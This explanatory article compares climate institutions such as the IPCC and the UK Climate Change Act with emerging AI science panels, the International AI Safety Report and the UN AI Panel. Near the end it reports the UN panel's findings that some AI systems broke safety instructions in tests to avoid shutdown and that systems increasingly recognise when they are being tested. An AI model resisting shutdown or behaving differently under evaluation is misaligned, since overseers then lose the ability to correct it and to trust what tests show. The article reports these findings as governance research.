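# Climate institutions as models for governing AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks

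## Which climate institutions are copied, and why

Climate institutions are the expert panels, laws and numerical limits that governments use to understand global warming and curb their own contribution to it. Since the end of 2018, politicians, researchers and technology executives have proposed copying them for other dangers that could affect the whole world: artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, drug-resistant infections, nuclear war, and sometimes catastrophic risk in general. Three models come up repeatedly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports what scientists know. The UK's Climate Change Act sets out what the government must do, and the independent Climate Change Committee checks whether it is doing it. The carbon budget is a limit on how much more people can emit.

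### What the three models are

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They write assessments of what the research shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree, and thousands more scientists comment on the drafts. The IPCC (2024) describes the assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". An assessment may include an estimate of what two degrees of warming would probably do to harvests, but not a recommendation to tax petrol. Government delegates then approve a short summary line by line, which gives the findings a standing that an ordinary scientific review lacks. The first assessment came out in 1990 and helped lead to the UN climate treaty of 1992.

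The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 applies to a single government. Since 2019 its long-term target has been net zero by 2050, meaning that by then the UK must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Ministers must meet the target through five-year caps on national emissions, each set at least 12 years before it begins. The Climate Change Committee says this notice gives policymakers, businesses and individuals time to prepare. The Committee, made up largely of senior academics, advises on the level of each cap and reports to Parliament every year on progress, but it cannot set the caps or punish a government that misses one.

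"Carbon budget" has two meanings, and a proposal to borrow the idea could refer to either. A legal carbon budget is a five-year cap on all the main greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The UK government's *Carbon Budgets* lists caps falling from 3,018 million tonnes for 2008–12 to 535 million for 2038–42. The remaining carbon budget is a scientific estimate of how much more carbon dioxide people worldwide can emit while keeping warming below a chosen level with a chosen probability. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put it at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

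The remaining carbon budget depends heavily on the chosen probability of staying under the temperature limit. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), which is by a different team, gives 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C and only 30 billion for an 83% chance. Researchers calculate this remaining budget from a temperature and a probability they are given, whereas a legislature chooses the size of a legal budget.

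The British switch to net zero shows how scientific findings, legal targets and outside monitoring fit together. Governments chose the 1.5°C limit on warming in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Diski and Collington (2024), in *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK*, trace what followed. In 2018 the IPCC concluded that staying within that limit would take net zero emissions by 2050. The Committee then advised the UK to adopt that date, and the target became law in June 2019. The Committee now reports on progress towards it.

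### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm across the world. Existential risk is the kind of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe that killed 50 to 100 million people, but humanity recovered from it.

Writers define catastrophic and existential risk differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allows eventual recovery, so they treat the two kinds of risk as separate categories. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think the term "existential risk" is too vague to be very useful. Popular definitions refer to the loss of humanity's future "potential", which Beard and Kemp say means either the writer's own vision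 of a high-tech utopia or nothing very definite. They would prefer researchers to specify what is under threat (for example, all of humanity or global industrial society) and ask how much a process such as warming adds to the danger.

Climate institutions correct themselves as they go. The IPCC is in its seventh round of assessments, and Britain's target for cutting emissions by 2050 rose from 60% in the draft bill to 80% in the Act and 100% in 2019. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, as Grey and Segerie point out, so a body that guards against one has to get much more right beforehand.

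### Why climate became the model

People who worry about these other risks look to climate institutions partly because the problems are similar. Emissions from any country warm every country, so none can solve the problem alone. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who haven't been born and can't vote. A government that delays action saves money now and leaves others to deal with the consequences, and governments are tempted to put off spending on pandemic defences or AI safety for the same reason. The Act was meant to remove that temptation. Its premise, according to the Committee (quoted by Diski and Collington), was that politicians might disagree on how to respond to climate change but "shouldn't disagree on whether to respond".

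Another likeness between AI and climate change is uncertainty. An article from the United Nations University compared the complexity and ambiguity surrounding the two, and argued that an IPCC for AI would give governments a base of facts against which to measure progress. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt complained that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the main risks lie. They liked the IPCC's restraint, arguing that a panel that stays out of primary research and policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role, and would also be cheap to run.

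The argument for looking at the Act is a little different. Greenhouse gases come from every part of the economy, and Diski and Collington observe that AI is spreading through the economy in much the same way. Regulators in both fields also face a group of very powerful companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body that commissioned their study, also looked for lessons for AI in two other British regimes, medicines and finance, which cover narrower sectors.

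Climate institutions are also copied because they already exist and the risk they address is well studied. Beard and Kemp count climate change among the best-studied global risks, and the IPCC is approaching its fortieth year. The Climate Change Committee lists Denmark, France, Mexico, Sweden and New Zealand among the countries that based their own laws on Britain's Climate Change Act. This is decent evidence that other countries can adapt the Act, but weaker evidence that it can be adapted to other problems, since all of these countries were trying to control the same gases.

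Climate governance as a whole has a poor record. In October 2026, UNEP called a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit "inevitable" after "decades of insufficient climate action", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but it attributes this partly to the energy shock from the conflict with Iran.

Governments have approved the IPCC's summaries for more than three decades and still acted too slowly. Some people propose a panel for AI or pandemics in the hope that governments will act on its findings, and this record is a reason to doubt that they would. Defenders of the IPCC can fairly reply that its job is to inform governments, that it did so, and that nobody knows how much worse things would be without it.

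### The main borrowings so far

Most of the copying to date has been of the IPCC, and most of it has been for AI:

- December 2018: Canada and France announce the mandate of an International Panel on AI, whose history appears in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019).
- January 2020: the panel, originally modelled on the IPCC, is now the Global Partnership on AI, as Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reports.
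- October 2023: Suleyman and Schmidt call for an "IPCC for AI", and eight days later Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, publish design principles for one.
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio goes on to chair the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of advanced AI.
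- October 2024: Diski and Collington publish their study of the Climate Change Act as a source of lessons for AI regulation.
- November 2025: Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, describe the IPCC's approach as a "blueprint" for assessing AI risks.
- February 2026: the UN General Assembly appoints 40 experts to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel).

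Others have proposed panels on drug resistance, pandemics and nuclear war; laws modelled on the Act; and budgets that would cap computing power or risk.

### How to test a borrowing

An institution built for one problem may not work on a similar one. For each feature of a climate institution, it helps to ask what problem it solved, what conditions it relied on, and whether the other risk meets those conditions. The features should be judged separately because a government could sensibly copy one part of the Climate Change Act and leave the rest. Four conditions matter most.

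The first is a cause that people can measure. Greenhouse gas emissions from a power station and a cow can both be measured in tonnes and added to a total that a legislature can cap. The measurements are still rough. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put global emissions in 2023 at the equivalent of 56.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while national inventories added up to 10.6 billion less, mainly because the two methods treat forests and other land differently. But both methods count the same sort of thing. For AI, the usual candidate for such a measure is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, but how closely compute tracks danger is an open question. For pandemics, it's hard to think of any single quantity that would work.

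The IPCC's first authors also had decades of openly published research to assess, because scientists had been debating carbon dioxide and warming since at least the 1950s. Suleyman and Schmidt concede that much of the most advanced work on AI happens inside companies. They propose a trusted body to which companies would report, with public information filling the gaps where companies refuse full access. That might work, but the panel would depend on the goodwill of the firms it assesses, a problem the IPCC mostly avoids by reviewing published papers.

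Climate change also unfolds over decades, whereas a new virus can spread around the world in a few months. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by about 0.27°C a decade. That is fast by geological standards, but slow enough that a panel can spend years on an assessment without its main findings becoming outdated, and Parliament can fix a cap 12 years ahead. Because the harm builds up gradually, a country that misses one target also has a chance to do better on the next.

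The last condition is that the harm has many sources. China produces 32% of global fossil emissions, the largest share of any country, and Britain produces about 1% of the world's greenhouse gases. No single power station can cause a catastrophe, so if most emitters cut their emissions, the world gets most of the benefit. An engineered pandemic could start in one laboratory, and compliance by all the others might then do little good. But having fewer sources can also make regulation easier. If only a few companies can train the most powerful AI models, a regulator has far fewer firms to watch than a climate ministry does, and may not need an economy-wide cap.

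Diski and Collington stress that the Act passed when political support was unusually strong, with only five MPs voting against it, and that it built on an existing environmental regulator and existing capacity to gather data.

Two features of the Act show why the questions are worth asking separately. The 12-year notice solved a planning problem, because power stations and factories take years to finance and build. It relied on harm that builds slowly and on a unit, the tonne, that will mean the same thing in 12 years. AI probably meets neither condition, since nobody can say with much confidence what a given amount of compute will be able to do by then. The yearly report to Parliament exists because governments are poor judges of their own progress. It needs independent experts, good information and an attentive legislature, but it doesn't need slow-moving harm or a stable unit. A government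 could therefore plausibly copy it for AI or pandemics, provided that the experts can get the information.

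## How the IPCC reaches findings that governments accept

Very few scientific bodies that review research for governments let them edit the result, but the IPCC does. Its member governments order each report, agree on its outline, comment on the drafts and approve the wording of its summary. By the time the IPCC publishes a finding, they have already agreed to it. This arrangement gives the panel much of its authority but also causes many of its problems, so anyone who copies the IPCC has to decide whether to include it.

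### From the outline to the final draft

An assessment cycle takes five to eight years. Three working groups each write a report. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second its impacts and how people can adapt, and the third ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines the three. The most recently completed cycle, the sixth, ran from October 2015 to July 2023, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*.

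Each report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2018), governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and settle its outline, schedule and budget. Disputes can therefore start before anyone begins writing the report. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on eight years of observing IPCC sessions, reports that some governments have opposed even the term "fossil fuel" in an outline. But an outline contains only chapter titles and short bullet points, which leaves authors a lot of freedom.

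Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors. The bureau of each working group, a small team of experts elected by governments, selects them. It must seek a range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, and a balance of regions and sexes. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. More than 700 people served as selected authors in the sixth cycle (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*), and many others contributed passages.

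The first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. A revised draft then goes to both experts and governments for at least another eight weeks. Governments can object to anything in a chapter at this stage, but the authors decide how to respond. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who help keep it balanced and can't be authors or reviewers of the same material. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online. By the IPCC's own counts, the three main reports of the sixth cycle drew nearly 200,000 comments and cited more than 66,000 references.

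Even an effort on this scale covers a shrinking share of the field. The first assessment cited a number of studies equal to 60% of the climate papers in a large academic database, and the sixth only about 15%, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025). Some of the fall may be because authors have become more selective, but the risk of missing something important has probably grown. The reports have also become longer. Two of the three main reports in the sixth cycle ran to more than 2,000 pages and the third to more than 3,000, so hardly anyone outside the field reads a whole chapter, and ministers and journalists read the summary instead.

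### Saying how sure the authors are

Authors have to state how certain each main finding is, in words with fixed meanings. The IPCC calls this calibrated language, and its guidance provides two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how well the studies agree. Where authors can put a probability on a result, they use a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability |
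|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The fixed terms let readers follow a question from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it judged it extremely likely (at least 95%) that human influence was the dominant cause. In 2021 the IPCC used a word from outside the scale, calling it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet.

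A "likely" range on the IPCC's scale leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the truth lies outside it, which is a lot if the outcomes outside it are disastrous. It is also easier to be sure of a vague statement than a precise one, so making a finding less precise can raise the confidence assigned to it.

### Approving the summary line by line

The IPCC's procedures set out three levels of endorsement. Governments accept each working group's full report by agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing it line by line. They adopt the longer part of the synthesis report by agreeing to each section, and they approve the summary for policymakers by agreeing to each line.

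The co-chairs of the working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, oversee a drafting team that summarizes the report in about 30 pages. Delegates and authors then meet for about a week, or two weeks if online. Staff project the text onto a screen, sentence by sentence. Each sentence stands unless a delegate objects, in which case the authors on the podium explain the science and suggest other wording.

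When delegations can't agree on a sentence in the full session, the chair moves the dispute elsewhere. If only a few delegations are unhappy, they go into a "huddle" with the authors, often in a corridor. A larger number form a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any deal goes back to the full session. If there is no deal and only a few countries still object, the IPCC can record their dissent in a footnote or in the minutes. If many object, the IPCC usually deletes the sentence.

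Governments haggle over individual sentences, such as one about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for developed countries only. In 2014 the third working group's draft summary noted that the Protocol did not directly regulate developing countries' emissions, which had grown rapidly over the past decade. Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* reproduces the comments that governments sent in beforehand. One asked for the phrase to be deleted. Another asked that it refer to developing countries as a group, because only some of them had seen rapid growth. A comment from the other side called a line about developed countries' responsibility for past emissions "biased and factually incorrect", on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48% of the total since 1850.

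Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and any of these sentences could have affected who would have to cut emissions under it. De Pryck lists the paragraph on Kyoto's effectiveness among those that caused open conflict at the approval session. Governments finally approved a sentence saying that the Protocol "offers lessons" on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness, without specifying the lessons.

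Delegates could demand changes to that sentence and block it, but they could not dictate a replacement. The authors judge whether new wording fits the underlying report, and De Pryck says that the IPCC could not overrule them without severe criticism. Once a working group has approved a summary, the full panel of governments cannot alter it. The authors control the chapters, but after governments accept the report, the authors may make substantive changes only to keep it consistent with the summary. An edit that a delegate secures in the summary can therefore lead to a change in a chapter.

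As a last resort, authors can also threaten to resign. In the same round of reports, governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that their threat to resign "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative". The two camps reached agreement the next day.

### What government involvement buys and costs

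Approval gives governments a stake in the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest assessment because all of them had approved it. Delegates to the UN climate talks can't easily dispute a statement their own government has already accepted, so they can argue about what to do without first debating the science again. Buck and colleagues consider this shared basis a core function of the IPCC that a faster or more complete literature review would not replace.

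The editing can also improve the text. De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some make abstract passages more concrete. Other environmental assessments have copied the method, including the global panel on biodiversity.

The most obvious drawback is the time this takes. Negotiations over the first synthesis, in 1990, ended a day late at four in the morning, with delegates crowding the podium and shouting at each other. Sessions can still overrun badly. One in Hangzhou in early 2025 dealt only with outlines and schedules, yet it ran more than 30 hours over, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025).

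It is harder to judge how much approval distorts the science. Sir John Houghton, who co-chaired the first working group, wrote in 2007 that no wording had ever changed for political or ideological reasons, but the Kyoto sentence and the 2014 fight over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income suggest otherwise. Some of the authors involved in that fight complained that the summary for policymakers had ended up being written by policymakers. De Pryck adds that authors may censor themselves before a session, once the written comments have shown them what governments will not accept.

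Houghton's claim holds up better for physical science. In the early years, Saudi Arabia and the United States tried to keep attention on the remaining uncertainties, but the statements about human influence became firmer with each report. The worst fights in 2014 were about which countries are responsible and whether a treaty has worked. A few determined governments can delay a summary or make it vaguer, but they would struggle to make it false because the authors have to consent to changes. Delegates don't go through the chapters line by line, so a careful reader can often find in them what the summary leaves out.

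Consensus still gives objectors considerable power. The rules let the IPCC proceed and note a dissent, but governments dislike being named in a footnote, and the chair wants everyone to agree. Delegates can also use up time by reopening passages already settled. In the first two cycles, lobbyists for the fossil fuel industry and for environmental groups could also propose wording from the floor. That ended in 1995, at a session where people saw an industry lobbyist passing notes to the Saudi delegation.

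### Who is in the room

All 195 member governments may take part in an approval, but far fewer do. On average, 111 have attended each session to approve a synthesis report, and Hughes counts about 30 as core participants. In the sixth cycle's three working group approvals, the European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Of the 177 countries that have attended at least one synthesis approval, 104 typically sent a single delegate. One person cannot follow a contact group and the main session at once, and would find it hard to last through the all-night sittings at the end.

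Poorer countries are at a disadvantage long before the session. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a 2025 draft paper by Hughes for the designers of a panel on drug-resistant infections, describes the obstacles. Only half of developing countries' national contact points nominated authors for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90% in developed countries. Many authors in poorer countries lack access to journals, and some don't have a reliable internet connection. When the sixth cycle's author meetings moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, a few of these authors were cut off altogether.

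The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied more than a third of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessment cycles.

The IPCC has tried to broaden participation. A trust fund pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel to meetings, although some have had to go home before sessions that ran late had finished. Authorship has become more diverse, and the sixth assessment cycle had the widest mix of regions and sexes so far. Developing countries' attendance has changed less. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 75 developing countries attended the IPCC's full meetings, compared with 134 at the annual UN climate summits.

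Developing countries' participation in the IPCC matters for trust in its findings as well as for fairness. Many of these countries have no national climate assessment and depend on the IPCC's. Bert Bolin, the panel's first chair, argued that many countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated".

The approval session partly makes up for the imbalance among authors. Hughes describes it as the point where developing countries can challenge an account of climate change written mainly by scientists from richer ones. India has done this with delegations averaging fewer than three people. A panel that dropped government approval to avoid politics would also lose this check, and the countries with the most scientists would have more say.

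### Did the reports change policy?

Of the IPCC's reports, the first is the most likely to have led to a treaty. It came out in 1990, the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee the same year, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Hughes measures the IPCC's success by the convention, because the report gave negotiators a common understanding of the problem.

But governments were already considering a treaty. In 1988, before the IPCC had written anything, the General Assembly asked it to suggest elements for a possible climate convention. The report probably made agreement easier and shaped the convention's content, but governments might have agreed on a convention without it.

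Later reports both informed negotiations and supported decisions that governments had already made. A figure in the fourth assessment showed how developed and developing countries might divide emissions cuts. Negotiators at the Bali summit in 2007 rejected the approach, but the figure still shaped their discussions. A 2000 special report on forests and land use supplied a scientific basis for rules that governments had already agreed in the Kyoto Protocol for political and economic reasons.

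The 1.5°C limit also began with politicians. Scientists had paid it little attention before governments wrote it into the 2015 Paris Agreement as a diplomatic compromise and invited the IPCC to study it. The IPCC's 2018 report showed when emissions would have to reach net zero to meet the limit, which gave governments a target date, and Britain's net zero law followed within a year.

This is an unusually direct link between an IPCC report and a statute, but it is a single case, and mass protests that spring were pushing ministers the same way. Britain also already had the Climate Change Act and its Committee. Other governments responded very differently to the same report. The United States approved the summary but put on record that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. At the UN climate summit that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a motion to "welcome"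 the report. An assessment seems to have most effect where someone in the country has a duty to use it.

Reports can be useful even when ministers ignore them. Campaigners have cited approved summaries in court as evidence against governments, which are poorly placed to dispute a text they agreed to. The Paris Agreement also gave the assessments a formal role for the first time, as a source for the global stocktake, a review of countries' collective progress every five years. Because of that role, governments now have a reason to dispute when reports are published.

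### The seventh cycle

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and as of early December 2026 governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should come out. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three finished before the second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

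The case for going slower has some merit. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and meeting the 2028 date would leave them less than three years. Governments with small climate departments already struggle to review drafts. In an older IPCC survey, almost a third of the developing and transition countries that replied had reviewed no part of the third or fourth assessment. But the least developed countries and small islands, which have some of the smallest departments, are asking for the faster schedule. An envoy from one Pacific state called the delay a "travesty". Concern for participation is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for seeking a delay, especially among the large oil producers.

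Governments discussed the question at six meetings in a row without success. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they at least narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
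| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before the summit. But the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028, according to Bomzan, and under all four options only the physical science report would be out by then. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether ministers will have the other two reports at the summit.

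The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree a budget, leaving the panel in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) described as a "serious funding crisis". Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment". Delegates met again online in early December. On 4 December they approved a budget for 2027, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* puts at $11.7 million, but left the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March.

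Skea had warned in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable before the end of 2026. Unless that deadline is flexible, the countries that wanted to go slower have got their way without winning a vote. The IPCC announced that the new budget would allow work to continue on all the planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the first working group, called the announcement "misleading" and said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

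## Scientific panels for AI built on the IPCC model

Governments still cannot agree when the IPCC's next reports should come out. An AI panel that worked at the IPCC's pace would describe systems that were no longer in use, so most people who want an IPCC for AI want a faster one, and many want to keep governments out of it. There have been three serious attempts to create one since 2018. The first turned into a different kind of body. The other two, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel, are publishing, and governments do not approve the text of either.

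### The G7's International Panel on AI

Canada and France announced their panel in December 2018 and spent the next year trying to bring in the rest of the G7. The United States disliked the plan, as Simonite reported in January 2020, and joined only in May 2020, after the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the partnership as a body that carried out research on a range of AI issues and tried to connect theory with practice. The IPCC, by contrast, only reviews what others have published. The partnership grew to 28 countries and the European Union, and by August 2024 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had absorbed it. When the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made governments want a shared account of AI's risks, they started a new effort instead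 of building on the partnership.

### An IPCC without diplomats

In October 2023 the idea came back, this time from the industry. After their article calling for an IPCC for AI, Suleyman and Schmidt joined Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and four policy experts to publish a short design for an International Panel on AI Safety. Scientists from around the world would run the panel. It would cover safety and security, leave other questions about AI to other bodies, and have no power to regulate. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing detailed information. It would also need stable funding to keep its analysis independent.

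This design differs from the IPCC more than it first appears to. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers to staff and lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats", whereas governments have a say at almost every stage of the IPCC's work. The AI panel would also have gone beyond reviewing research by helping to develop new benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. This made sense because climate scientists had agreed on how to measure temperature long before the IPCC existed, but nobody had an equivalent for AI.

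Suleyman and Amodei both ran companies that the panel would have assessed. Its focus on safety and security would also have steered it away from jobs, copyright and market power, where those companies face much criticism. That doesn't make the design wrong, and the proposal did call for complete analytic independence. But it left the hardest questions for later: who would fund the panel, how to govern it, and how to win broad international support.

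### The International AI Safety Report

Less than a week later, governments met at Bletchley Park and agreed to something similar. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned it and put Bengio in charge. His team reviews published research on what the most advanced general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well people can test and control them. So far the team has published:

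- May 2024: an interim version, for the AI summit in Seoul
- January 2025: the first full edition, ahead of the summit in Paris
- October and November 2025: two short updates, the first on capabilities and risks and the second on safeguards
- February 2026: the second full edition, ahead of the summit in New Delhi

When asked that February what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They can now work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

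Governments can comment on the International AI Safety Report but can't block it. For the interim version, a panel of representatives from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN advised during the writing, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had the final say. The Irish representative thought the tone "excessively negative" and published a short dissent, but the text stood. At an IPCC approval session, an objection like that could have held up a paragraph for hours.

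Pouget and colleagues considered the interim version the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but listed its weaknesses. It left out systems that already affect many people, such as facial recognition and algorithms that recommend videos and posts. It covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits. The countries involved were mostly rich, and Britain had set the procedures on its own.

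The narrow scope is easy to defend because it helps a small team publish every year, but the narrow membership is a bigger problem if every country is meant to accept the findings.

### How the UN chose its panel

A UN advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and governments included one in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The General Assembly set up the panel by resolution on 26 August 2025. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that both critics and supporters were quick to call it an "IPCC for AI".

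More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's independent AI panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The members' three-year terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

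The panel was approved by a wide margin, but it lacks the backing of the United States, where most advanced AI comes from. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Two Americans still sit on the panel because members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

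The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from Africa. The panel's members are less concentrated in a few countries than the people who draft the IPCC's summaries. The resolution requires a balance of regions and sexes, but Chatham House warned that cost or visa rules could still exclude some people from meetings in Geneva and New York.

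### Independent of whom?

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration through a loose link and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government, and they alone decide what goes into their reports.

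The resolution also left out the panel's rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on much detail. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments sets the rules for drafting reports and handling conflicts of interest. The AI panel's two co-chairs (Bengio and the Nobel Prize-winning Filipino journalist Maria Ressa) and up to three vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves. They have a lot of freedom in doing so, but no outside body is responsible for checking how they use it.

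Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. That is difficult because companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and employ many of the people who understand them. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Four people out of 40 can't dictate a report, but they could soften it because the panel works by consensus.

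The panel's funding has also raised questions about its independence. Its listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't prove that anyone influenced the findings. But Suleyman and colleagues had made stable funding a condition of independence, and a panel that relies on voluntary donations doesn't meet it.

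Governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN staff, because UN agencies compete for control of AI policy. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from several other agencies. To protect the text, the three people who help with drafting and editing answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

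### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The IPCC's two rounds of outside comment alone take almost four months. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

The panel's deadline was the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had also created the Dialogue, a forum where governments discuss AI but do not negotiate a treaty. The UN (2026) expected more than 30 panel members to attend. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments that they could "no longer say we did not know", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

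The panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

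The panel found that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. It noted that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. It also took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it.

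Much of the rest concerns who benefits from AI. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. AI works poorly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages. One machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Safety Report focuses on advanced AI, which leaves less room for problems like this, though they may matter more to an Ethiopian health minister than loss of control over AI does.

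The evidence on how AI affects jobs is conflicting. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, which could explain part of the gap. Outside reviewers might have questioned the panel about this.

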